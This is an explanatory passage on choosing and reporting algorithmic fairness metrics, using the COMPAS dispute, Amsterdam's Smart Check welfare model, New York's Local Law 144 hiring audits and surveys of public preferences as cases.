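Both sides calculated their measures from these counts. ProPublica divided the mistakes by the number of people who did or did not reoffend. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) explains that Northpointe divided them by the number of people who received each label.

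| Measure | Side that relied on it | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-risk label, among those who did not reoffend | ProPublica | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label, among those who reoffended | ProPublica | 28% | 48% |
| Did not reoffend, among those labeled higher risk | Northpointe | 37% | 41% |
| Reoffended, among those labeled low risk | Northpointe | 35% | 29% |

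Northpointe said that the error rates ProPublica reported were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". This makes sense from the position of a judge, who sees the score and needs to know what it means but cannot know in advance who will reoffend. Northpointe added that unbiased scoring naturally produces unequal error rates when groups have different distributions of scores.

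In its reply, ProPublica argued from the perspective of the defendants, especially those whom COMPAS wrongly classed as future criminals. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that the same system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. Both sides gave reasons that others could examine. These did not end the dispute, but they made clear that it was partly about whose perspective should count.

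The two kinds of rate are easy to confuse, and ProPublica's reply confuses them. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants were misclassified as higher risk. The reply presents these figures as the share of higher-risk defendants who were misclassified. That share was lower for Black defendants than for white defendants, at 37% against 41%.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes a similar mistake with the likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher-risk label was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with the same label, but in its own counts, 59% of white defendants with that label reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The ratio measures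 how much the label raises the odds of reoffending, and Black defendants had higher odds before the label was taken into account.

A ratio of selection rates can also mislead when the label being counted is a harm. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) found that COMPAS failed demographic parity but passed disparate impact, which is usually the same comparison expressed as a ratio. In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS labeled 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants as higher-risk, a ratio of 1.69, which is well above the 0.8 threshold. But that threshold assumes that the label is a benefit. If the low-risk label counts as the favorable outcome, the rates are 41% and 65%, and the ratio of 0.63 fails.

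### What later analyses of COMPAS settled

Barenstein found a mistake in ProPublica's data. To measure reoffending over two years, ProPublica should have included only people whom it could follow for that long. It applied this rule only to people who did not reoffend, and kept 998 reoffenders whose COMPAS screening was too recent. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
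| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Negative predictive value (share of low-risk labels that were correct) | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |

The false positive rates did not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. The false negative rates barely changed, because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still held after the correction.

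Northpointe's measure was more sensitive to the correction, which widened the gap in positive predictive value from 4 points to about 6. An auditor with a 5-point tolerance would have passed COMPAS on the original data and probably failed it on the corrected data. Northpointe used the same faulty files in its reply, as did many researchers, including Chouldechova. The errors don't affect her general result. It still rules out satisfying both sides' definitions with an imperfect score like COMPAS, because the corrected base rates differ by 13 points.

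Northpointe had also objected to ProPublica grouping medium scores with high ones. When ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be labeled high risk, compared with about twice as likely when medium scores were included.

However, a gap in error rates does not show that a tool uses race. According to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), models that consider only age and criminal history can look as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, because the Black and white defendants in the data differed in age. This weakens an accusation that Northpointe designed a racially biased formula, but the tool's mistakes still harm the same people.

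An audit's result can also depend on how long it follows defendants. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, compared how soon Black and white defendants with the same risk label had a new arrest. They found no significant difference over short periods, but after about nine months a difference became detectable among defendants labeled low risk, and it persisted when they compared people with identical scores. A six-month study could therefore conclude that a low-risk label meant the same for both groups, while a two-year study could conclude that it did not. The difference may have begun before nine months, since a test can't reliably detect one until enough arrests have occurred.

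The choice of groups could have changed Northpointe's conclusion as well. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. COMPAS therefore performed badly on sex by the standard Northpointe used to defend it on race. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says of ProPublica and Northpointe that "Both were right", which is fair for the main figures. The later analyses corrected the data and explained how both claims could be true, but they could not settle whether fairness should be defined by a judge's question or a defendant's.

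### The definition Amsterdam chose

Amsterdam's officials chose a fairness definition and gave a reason for it before they used their model, Smart Check, on live welfare applications. The model was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which applications to investigate. An investigator can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so a mistaken flag can be distressing even if the applicant eventually receives the money.

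Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the project. The main article, by Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025), is also available as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The technical analysis is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

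Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, to calculate a risk score, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. It did not use sex or nationality. The city judged fairness by the "false positive share", which is the share of all people in a group who are wrongly flagged. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They considered the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, but thought it reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

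Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Group worse off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

By the false discovery rate, the model was biased against Dutch applicants, and by the other three it was biased against non-Dutch applicants. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the measure. It is 4 points for the false positive share but 18 points for the false positive rate, although both count the same wrongly flagged people. The difference lies in the denominator. If p is the share of a group that really needs investigation, then

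false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate.

The figures imply that p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate were therefore a smaller part of their group, so the two groups' false positive shares differed less than their false positive rates. If the city had adjusted the model to give both groups a false positive share of 15%, the false positive rates would have been about 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have been about a third more likely to face an investigation than a Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong. The city's aim of spreading needless investigations evenly supports either measure, because it does not specify whether to spread them over all applicants or only over those who had done nothing wrong.

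### Before and after reweighting

In the city's tests, the original model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

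The city tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. Among applications that had not deserved investigation, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and deserving investigation, so the model would tend to rely less on characteristics common among non-Western applicants when flagging applications.

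After the reweighting, people with Western and non-Western nationalities had almost the same false positive share, which was the measure the city had chosen. But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew substantially. The difference between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct, remained.

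Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off between definitions by describing it as mathematically guaranteed and saying that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. Unequal base rates prevent an imperfect model from satisfying all the definitions at once, but a model that fails several of them badly can still improve on all of them. The larger gap in the false discovery rate resulted from this particular correction, and the city could have found it by calculating one more number from the same confusion matrices.

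### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people for investigation than before, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

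The earlier tests used applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants, whereas the pilot used new applications and had real consequences. The training data were also unlike normal applications. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was probably too low for the pilot, which would explain the large number of flags but not why the bias reversed.

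A fall in the base rate can raise the false positive share even if the false positive rate stays the same. Suppose the false positive rates were 28% and 37%, as in the example above, but only a tenth of live applicants in each group needed investigation. The false positive shares would rise from 15% in both groups to about 25% for Dutch applicants and 33% for non-Dutch applicants. The original gap would return, so a lower base rate alone cannot explain a reversal.

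Chance may have contributed to the difference between men and women. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of 800 men and 24.4% of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22% higher in relative terms but only 4.4 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 4 points. A fairness claim based on one set of old applications also needed a margin of error, and a check on newer data before officials relied on it.

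In November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. The city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Smart Check failed a standard of equal treatment, but it is less clear whether it was worse than the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says the city could no longer make that comparison because the model had fully replaced the first screening during the pilot, but the Pulitzer Center's article says that a person reviewed the same applications in parallel.

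The city's public statement is much less specific than its internal analysis. Its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register says that the model treats groups "more equally" than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, but doesn't name a measure. The entry marks the system as out of use, but after an update in September 2025 it still made this claim and did not report the pilot's results. It says the pilot ran from April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.

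The journalists' evidence has limits too. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals. The city could not reproduce its original training and test sets, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report. Lighthouse Reports says the differences do not change the substance of the findings.

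### New York's prescribed metric

In New York City, a rule specifies the metric that auditors must use. Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. CIO Dive reported that enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

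The audit calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics* explains that auditors calculate ratios of selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, and can use scoring rates instead. It says a ratio below 0.80, the four-fifths convention, is a sign of possible adverse impact.

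The combinations can reveal disparities that the separate comparisons miss. Suppose a tool screens 100 people in each of four groups.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racial group X | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Racial group Y | 40 | 60 | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | |

The impact ratio is 1 for both sex and race, but only 0.67 (40 / 60) for women in group X and men in group Y. An employer that could choose its own groups might report only the ratios for sex and race.

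A prescribed formula makes audits easier to compare and leaves employers less room to search for a flattering metric. Comparisons still need care, because the same tool can produce different ratios for employers with different applicants.

The formula is also no evidence that selection rates are the right thing to compare. The impact ratio is a form of demographic parity, so it does not account for who would have done the job well. If the lender's models screened job applicants instead, with capable applicants in place of creditworthy ones, Model 2 would have a ratio of 1, while Model 1, at 0.76, would raise a warning. Yet only Model 1 gives capable applicants the same chance of selection in both groups, so an employer aiming for equal opportunity would have good reason to prefer it.

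The prescribed metric, the impact ratio, uses selection rates, which employers can calculate from hiring records alone. They usually can't calculate true positive rates, because they seldom learn how the people they rejected would have performed. This is a practical reason to prescribe a metric that every employer can report, but a good impact ratio does not prove that a tool is fair.

Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has so far been too weak to show how well the law could work. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city department responsible for enforcing it. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department found one compliance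 problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. It also reports that the department received only two complaints in two years, and that staff correctly routed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city's complaint line.

The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. According to a summary of the audit reposted by the local blog 100percentbronx (2025), job applicants often do not know that an employer is using such a tool, and the department struggled to identify violations when employers disclosed nothing. Employers with poor ratios may also be less willing to publish them. The average published ratio could therefore make the city's hiring tools look fairer than they are, even if every published audit used the formula correctly.

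## How people and selection guides choose a definition

Amsterdam's officials chose their own fairness definition, and New York City set one for employers by rule. Most researchers have neither an official role nor a rule to follow. They could look for a justification in public opinion, in the views of the people a model affects, or in a published guide that matches a description of the case to a definition.

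### Two surveys with different winners

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The workers imagined a loan officer with $50,000 and two applicants who each wanted all of it. They saw how reliably each applicant repaid loans, then rated three decisions from 1 (not fair at all) to 9 (completely fair):

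- give all the money to the applicant with the higher repayment rate;
- split it equally;
- divide it in proportion to the repayment rates, so that applicants with rates of 70% and 40% would get about $31,800 and $18,200.

In the first experiment, 200 people each saw one of four pairs of repayment rates. They rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal split for every pair, and fairer than giving the stronger applicant everything when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%. Another 1,800 people, who were also told the applicants' race, again generally preferred the proportional split. When the repayment rates were far apart, they rated giving everything to the stronger applicant as fairer than an equal split only if that applicant was Black.

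Saxena and colleagues interpret the main result as support for "calibrated fairness", which here means treating people in proportion to merit and is different from calibration within groups. The result is weak evidence against the rival definitions. One of them requires only that a worse applicant never do better than a stronger one, and all three decisions satisfy it. Someone who accepts that definition could still like the proportional split best, perhaps because it is a compromise between the other two.

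Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tested group definitions instead. They recruited 100 Mechanical Turk workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each worker compared up to 20 pairs of equally accurate algorithms. For each pair, the worker saw ten people's race, gender and true outcome, along with both algorithms' predictions, and picked the algorithm they considered more discriminatory. A program chose pairs that would help identify which of four definitions best explained the worker's answers.

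The researchers expected most workers to care about error rates in the crime scenario and accuracy in the cancer scenario. Instead, demographic parity best matched 80% of workers for crime and 73% for cancer. Most others did not clearly match any of the four definitions.

Demographic parity is also the easiest of the four to judge by eye, because it ignores the true outcomes. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) points out that people judging group fairness have to work out percentages in their heads, which even college-level laypeople often cannot do. To check whether this difficulty had affected their results, Srivastava and colleagues showed 20 workers the gaps already calculated. Demographic parity still matched 17 of the workers for crime, but only nine for cancer. Srivastava and colleagues describe both results as majorities, but nine is less than half, so the original cancer result may partly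 reflect how hard the other gaps were to see.

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Saxena and colleagues | Srivastava and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | Two individuals | Groups among ten people |
| Information about merit | Repayment rates | True outcomes |
| What the decision-maker does | Divides a sum of money | Makes yes-or-no predictions |
| Question | How fair is each decision? | Which algorithm is more discriminatory? |
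| Definitions tested | Three versions of individual fairness | Four versions of group fairness |

Neither study included the other's most popular definition among its options. The wording probably mattered too, because a question about discrimination draws attention to race and gender, while a list of repayment rates draws attention to merit. The results are therefore compatible, and neither study shows which definition people would choose from a full list.

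### Country and background information

*Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of four countries about hiring, an art prize and an employee award. Participants in China most often chose equalized odds, while those in Japan and the United States most often chose equal opportunity. French participants preferred "quantitative parity", which requires selecting the same number of people from each group, regardless of the groups' sizes.

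Only 1,533 of the 4,000 participants correctly answered at least half of the eight comprehension questions, and the analysis of preferences covers only them. In France, 241 of 1,000 passed. The survey is much larger than its predecessors, but the people who passed may not be typical of their countries.

Preferences can also change within one group of people. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people, most with some technical knowledge, about a system that detects cancer. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three final systems: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that was 88% accurate for A and 78% for B.

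Participants preferred equal accuracy when they knew nothing about the separate models or knew that they performed equally well. When the separate models differed in performance, participants gave the unequal system the highest average rating. This is strange because the equal system, with 88% accuracy for both races, is as good as the unequal one for A and better for B. The equal system's rating was not always clearly lower, but the pattern suggests that participants treated the separate models as a baseline and disliked departures from it. A researcher could therefore get a different answer from the same people by adding one sentence of background.

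### What 26 potential borrowers chose

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, gave people much more time and choice. They recruited 30 people in Glasgow who had no expertise in AI but might one day apply for a loan. Each spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a prototype tool, which displayed a credit model's predictions for 200 people in the German credit data. Participants chose which of the applicants' 20 characteristics the model should treat fairly and ranked the ones they chose. They then chose a metric for each and set a limit on how much unfairness they would accept.

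The main analysis covers the 26 participants who judged the model by its outcomes. The other four thought fairness depended on whether the model used the right information to assess what people could afford. Their view is reasonable, and leaving it out makes participants seem to agree more than all 30 did.

The 26 participants made 128 pairings of a characteristic with a metric.

| Metric | What it compares | Times chosen |
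| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same person's result before and after changing the characteristic | 31 |
| Custom definition | Usually a combination of existing metrics | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rates | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Selection rates among people who are alike in some relevant way | 18 |
| Consistency | Results for similar people | 18 |
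| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | 10 |
| Equal false positive rates or predictive parity | One rate in each group | 3 |
| Demographic parity | Selection rates | 0 |

Twenty participants used different metrics for different characteristics. One chose consistency for credit history, equal opportunity for foreign worker status, conditional statistical parity for gender and a custom definition for loan purpose. Participants often chose counterfactual fairness for age or for having a telephone because they thought these should not affect the result. Those who chose equalized odds for foreign worker status wanted to control errors both among people with good credit and among people with bad credit. Reporting only that "stakeholders prefer counterfactual fairness" would leave out these reasons.

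The meaning of the most popular choice also depends on how "counterfactual" is defined. The tool changed one characteristic and kept all the others the same. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) uses a stricter, causal version. In its example, a male job applicant scores 0.55, and his gender affects the score only through his job experience. Changing only his recorded gender would leave the score at 0.55, but also adjusting his experience to what it would have been had he been a woman lowers it to 0.48. A lender could pass the tool's test for gender by leaving gender out of the model, even if other information revealed it. Participants who wanted to remove the influence of gender might not have considered that enough.

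Participants set strict limits, averaging 6% for counterfactual fairness by age and 3.2% for equalized odds by foreign worker status, well below the 10% or 20% that Luo and colleagues describe as common among experts. With only 200 applicants, chance alone would usually produce a gap of more than 3.2 points, even between two groups of equal size, so a lender would need far more data to enforce such a limit. Some combinations in the custom definitions may also be mathematically impossible to satisfy.

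This is good evidence that people without technical training can give relevant reasons for choosing a metric, although nine participants said the metrics took considerable time and effort to understand. It is poor evidence of what borrowers in general want, because most participants were under 30 and nearly all had a degree. The gender results they saw were also unreliable, since the German credit data do not properly record sex.

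Other small studies found disagreement. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without technical training reached no consensus on a metric or even a type of metric, and only two favoured group fairness. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) sorted people's preferences about a job-matching system into five clusters, only one of which tended to prioritize disparate impact. How researchers ask the question also matters. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), participants mostly described individual fairness when asked to define fairness, but moved towards group fairness when asked how they would evaluate a list of candidates.

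### How practitioners choose

Professionals who build machine learning systems often choose a fairness metric less deliberately. According to Luo and colleagues' summary of earlier research, experts may take a metric from their organization's standard set or reuse one from an earlier project, and they often apply the same metric to every sensitive attribute. Reusing a metric makes projects easier to compare, but it doesn't show that the metric suits the new decision.

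For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy. The practitioners reported unclear definitions and little support for choosing metrics, and their teams often gave fairness lower priority than performance, deadlines and missing features. Interviews like these can identify such problems but can't measure how common they are.

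Software can help a team apply a fairness definition it has already chosen. *How Fair Are We?* (d'Aloisio, Di Sipio and colleagues, 2024) presents MODNESS, a tool that lets users write their own definition and then generates the code to test it. In the paper's university example, legal and admissions experts first decide that men and women should have the same chance of admission, and a data scientist then selects demographic parity.

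The same example shows how a team can lose the meaning of its question when turning it into a fairness definition. D'Aloisio and colleagues suggest equalized odds if the experts want to know whether admission depends only on school grades. But equalized odds compares people with the same true outcome. Conditional statistical parity seems a closer match because it can compare men and women with the same grades.

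### What agreement can justify

Srivastava and colleagues argue that because algorithms affect people's lives, the most appropriate definition is the one that best matches people's idea of fairness in the given setting. This argument has some merit, because a definition that the people affected find absurd needs a very good defence. But a majority can approve of a rule that harms a minority, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that following the most popular choice may not protect anyone from a bias that most of society shares.

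The samples weaken the argument further. Of the workers in the crime and cancer study, 74% were liberal, compared with 33% of the US population, and none had a personal stake in the answer. Even a perfect sample would not settle the moral question. For example, race changed how people rated the loan decisions, which some readers will see as support for correcting past injustice and others will see as discrimination.

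Surveys are more useful for the factual parts of a justification. For example, borrowers know more than researchers about how much a default would hurt them, and the size of that harm affects which of the lender's models is best for group B. If borrowers thought a default would hurt them half as much as a repaid loan would help them, Model 3 would benefit group B most. The author would still have to defend choosing the model that is best for the worse-off group, but would have some evidence for the estimate of harm.

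### A decision diagram, step by step

Several authors have published guides to choosing a definition. Ferrara lists guides by Buijsman and by Majumder and colleagues, and Matos and colleagues' diagram covers clinical prediction. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, instead explain the philosophical and legal ideas behind each metric. The decision diagram by Makhlouf and colleagues is among the most detailed. It recommends some definitions, warns against others and rules some out. Its main questions are:

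1. Is the complaint about the use of a sensitive attribute, or about unequal results? If it is about use, the diagram recommends causal definitions.
2. Is there likely to be discrimination against a combination of attributes, deliberate manipulation of a group metric, or a group with too little data? If so, it generally recommends individual fairness.
3. Does a law or policy set a standard for selection rates? If so, it recommends demographic parity.
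4. Are the recorded outcomes reliable? If not, it recommends demographic parity, or conditional statistical parity if a legitimate factor explains the difference between groups.
5. Does fairness depend more on precision (positive predictive value) or recall (true positive rate)?
6. Is the cut-off fixed, or does it move?
7. Which is worse, a false positive or a false negative?

Suppose two people apply the diagram to the lender and agree that the complaint is about unequal approvals, that nothing in the second question applies, and that no standard governs selection rates. The result then depends on their remaining answers.

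| Are the records reliable? | Emphasis | Cut-off | Recommended definition | Model that satisfies it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Not asked | Not asked | Demographic parity | Model 2 |
| Yes | Recall and false negatives | Fixed | Equal opportunity | Model 1 |
| Yes | Precision and false positives | Fixed | Predictive parity | Model 3 |
| Yes | Precision | Moves | Calibration | All three, if they share a calibrated score |

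The diagram has narrowed the choice, but each of the three models is still a possible answer.

Even Makhlouf and colleagues treat loans inconsistently. When introducing the criteria, they argue that giving loans to as many deserving applicants as possible matters more for fairness than making sure every borrower deserves one. This favours recall, and therefore equal opportunity. They also use lending as an example of a cut-off that changes with the economy. But when explaining the diagram, they recommend predictive parity for loans, which the diagram gives only when precision is the priority and the cut-off is fixed.

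Their reason for the second recommendation is that real lenders, like New York's employers, can't calculate true positive rates directly, although the running example assumes that the lender can. Missing data are a good reason to report a different metric, but they do not make precision more important to fairness.

### Where two careful users could part ways

Some of the questions are mainly factual. The lender's staff can say whether the cut-off moves, and a lawyer can say whether a standard applies. The answers can change, though. For example, Makhlouf and colleagues cite US employment guidelines as a standard, but in 2026 the agency responsible planned to rescind them.

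Other questions need a value judgment:

- Reliable outcomes. Records can be accurate and still reflect an unjust history. In one of Makhlouf and colleagues' examples, reliable data show that only 5% of chief executives at the largest US companies are women. One user might accept this as the truth about the world, while another might not want a model to reproduce it.
- Legitimate factors. If education explains why an employer hires more men, one user may consider the gap acceptable. Another may object that access to education was itself unequal.
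- Precision or recall. Recall puts creditworthy applicants first. Makhlouf and colleagues note that the lender would have the opposite priority, because one default can cost it more than it earns in interest from a good loan.
- False positives or false negatives. The answer depends on how bad a default is for the borrower and how bad a rejection is for someone who would have repaid.

Makhlouf and colleagues write that users can usually check their criteria without expertise in the field, but that identifying the sources of bias requires a deep understanding of the application. They admit that choosing between precision and recall is often hard. They considered marking a default answer for unclear cases but thought it would often lead to a poor choice, and they warn users not to follow the diagram mechanically.

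Their case for the diagram rests on examples, which show how it works but not whether different users would reach the same answer. Researchers could test this by having several people separately apply the diagram to the same case description, then comparing their answers to every question. Resolving a disagreement about whether loan officers applied deadlines evenly would require better evidence, while resolving one about precision and recall would require a moral argument.

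The Glasgow study hints at what such a test might find. Its participants saw the same data, model and explanations, but still chose seven different metrics for gender. They had no diagram to follow, and one might have brought their choices closer together. But even perfect agreement would only show that the questions were clear. For instance, the diagram recommends demographic parity when outcomes are unreliable, and everyone who followed it would adopt that judgment whether or not equal selection rates helped the people concerned. Citing the diagram's recommendation is therefore a poor justification by itself. Researchers would justify their choice much better by giving their answers to the diagram's questions, with reasons.

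## How to report several definitions so that studies can be compared

If one team evaluates a loan model by equal opportunity and another evaluates a rival model by demographic parity, a bank cannot use the two papers to decide which model is fairer, even if both teams justify their choice well, because the papers report different metrics. To make the studies comparable, both teams need to report some of the same metrics, in addition to the one that matters most to them.

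### What to report

A study of a model that makes yes-or-no decisions could report six things:

1. A primary definition and the reason for choosing it. The paper's main claim about fairness rests on this definition, so the author should fix it, along with the groups and the acceptable gap, before seeing the results.
2. Four rates for each group, whatever the primary definition is: selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value. If the model produces a score, the author adds a calibration table for each group.
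3. The confusion-matrix counts for each group.
4. A confidence interval for each gap.
5. The counts at several other cut-offs.
6. Accuracy for each group, next to the accuracy of the same model before any mitigation.

The four rates are enough to check demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, and some of them often change separately in benchmarks. Readers can calculate other rates from the counts, so listing more would add little.

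### What readers can calculate from the counts

The lender's counts fit in a small table.

| | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, all models | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Group B, Model 1 | 240 | 60 | 140 | 560 |
| Group B, Model 2 | 270 | 30 | 230 | 470 |
| Group B, Model 3 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 650 |

Another researcher could later use these 16 numbers to test definitions that the original author never considered. For example, Amsterdam's officials compared the share of each group that their model wrongly flagged for investigation. The nearest equivalent for a lender is the share of each group that it wrongly rejects. That share is 10% in group A (100 / 1,000). In group B, it is 6% under Model 1, 3% under Model 2 and 10% under Model 3. The next table gives the gaps for this definition and two others.

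| Definition | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal share of the group wrongly rejected | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Equal overall error rates | 0 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Rejections equally likely to be correct | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Readers can also turn a difference into a ratio, see which group is worse off, merge two groups, or weight wrong approvals and wrong rejections differently. They can do this for any definition that compares groups' decisions at the published cut-off.

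Counts at several cut-offs are even more useful. Suppose the three models are really one score with three cut-offs for group B, highest for Model 3 and lowest for Model 2. Subtracting one model's counts from another's shows that 31% of the people between the two higher cut-offs repaid, and 25% of those between the two lower ones. If the reported cut-offs are 0.35, 0.28 and 0.22, these repayment rates would fit a calibrated score. If they are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, the score greatly overestimates how likely these applicants are to repay.

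### What the counts leave out

Readers can't tell from counts at a single cut-off whether a score is calibrated. Model 1 approves 380 people in group B, and 63% of them repay. The score might have given each of them a 63% chance of repaying or a 95% chance, and the counts would be the same. Readers also can't use the counts to calculate AUROC or to compare the average scores of people who repaid between groups. Authors can supply most of the missing information with a table that divides each group into score bands and gives the number of people, their average score and the number who repaid in each band.

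Readers can't check individual fairness from this table because they would need information about particular people. Two models could each approve 240 creditworthy applicants in group B but choose different ones, and only one might treat similar applicants alike. Readers also can't split a published group, so they could not discover from this table that Model 1 treats two parts of group B very differently. To let readers check conditional statistical parity, the author would have to give separate counts for, say, each income level.

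Causal definitions need assumptions as well as data. The lender's approval rates would be the same whether group B's lower repayment rate came from lower incomes, worse loan terms or biased records. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three procedures for finding causal links on the same census income data. Depending on the procedure, a path relevant to fairness could appear, disappear or remain unresolved. They propose "Causal Cards", on which authors record their causal model, what it assumes and omits, and whether the finding holds under other defensible models. The example demonstrates the cards without testing them, but it shows why publishing the data alone would not settle a causal claim.

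### Uncertainty and accuracy

According to Matos and colleagues, studies that use fairness metrics rarely give confidence intervals, although groups often differ greatly in size. For reasonably large groups, the counts are enough to calculate one. If r is a group's rate and n is the denominator of that rate, the standard error of the gap is

√( r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A + r_B(1 − r_B)/n_B ),

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. For Model 1's true positive rates, this is 1.96 × √(0.16/500 + 0.16/300) = 0.057. The gap is zero in the test data, but a true gap of 5 points in either direction would be compatible with it. The interval covers only chance in who ended up in the test data. An author who claims that a training method is fair also has to train the model several times and report the spread.

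Reporting accuracy for each group shows whether a smaller gap helped anyone. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared an ordinary model with four mitigation methods on US census survey data. One method, which sets separate cut-offs to equalize error rates, narrowed the equalized odds gap across combined groups of race and sex by 8.7 points. It also reduced accuracy by 13.3 points, both for the whole population and for the worst-served group. Part of that loss occurred because the method optimized balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight, but the population lost 5.7 points on that measure too. Closing a gap by making predictions worse for everyone, as this method did, is called levelling down.

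### Small groups and privacy

Detailed counts can reveal private information. Suppose a lender's table shows that all three applicants from a minority group defaulted. Anyone who knows that a neighbour belongs to the group and applied for a loan can infer that the neighbour defaulted. If the lender omits that group's row but publishes totals, readers can recover it by subtracting the other rows.

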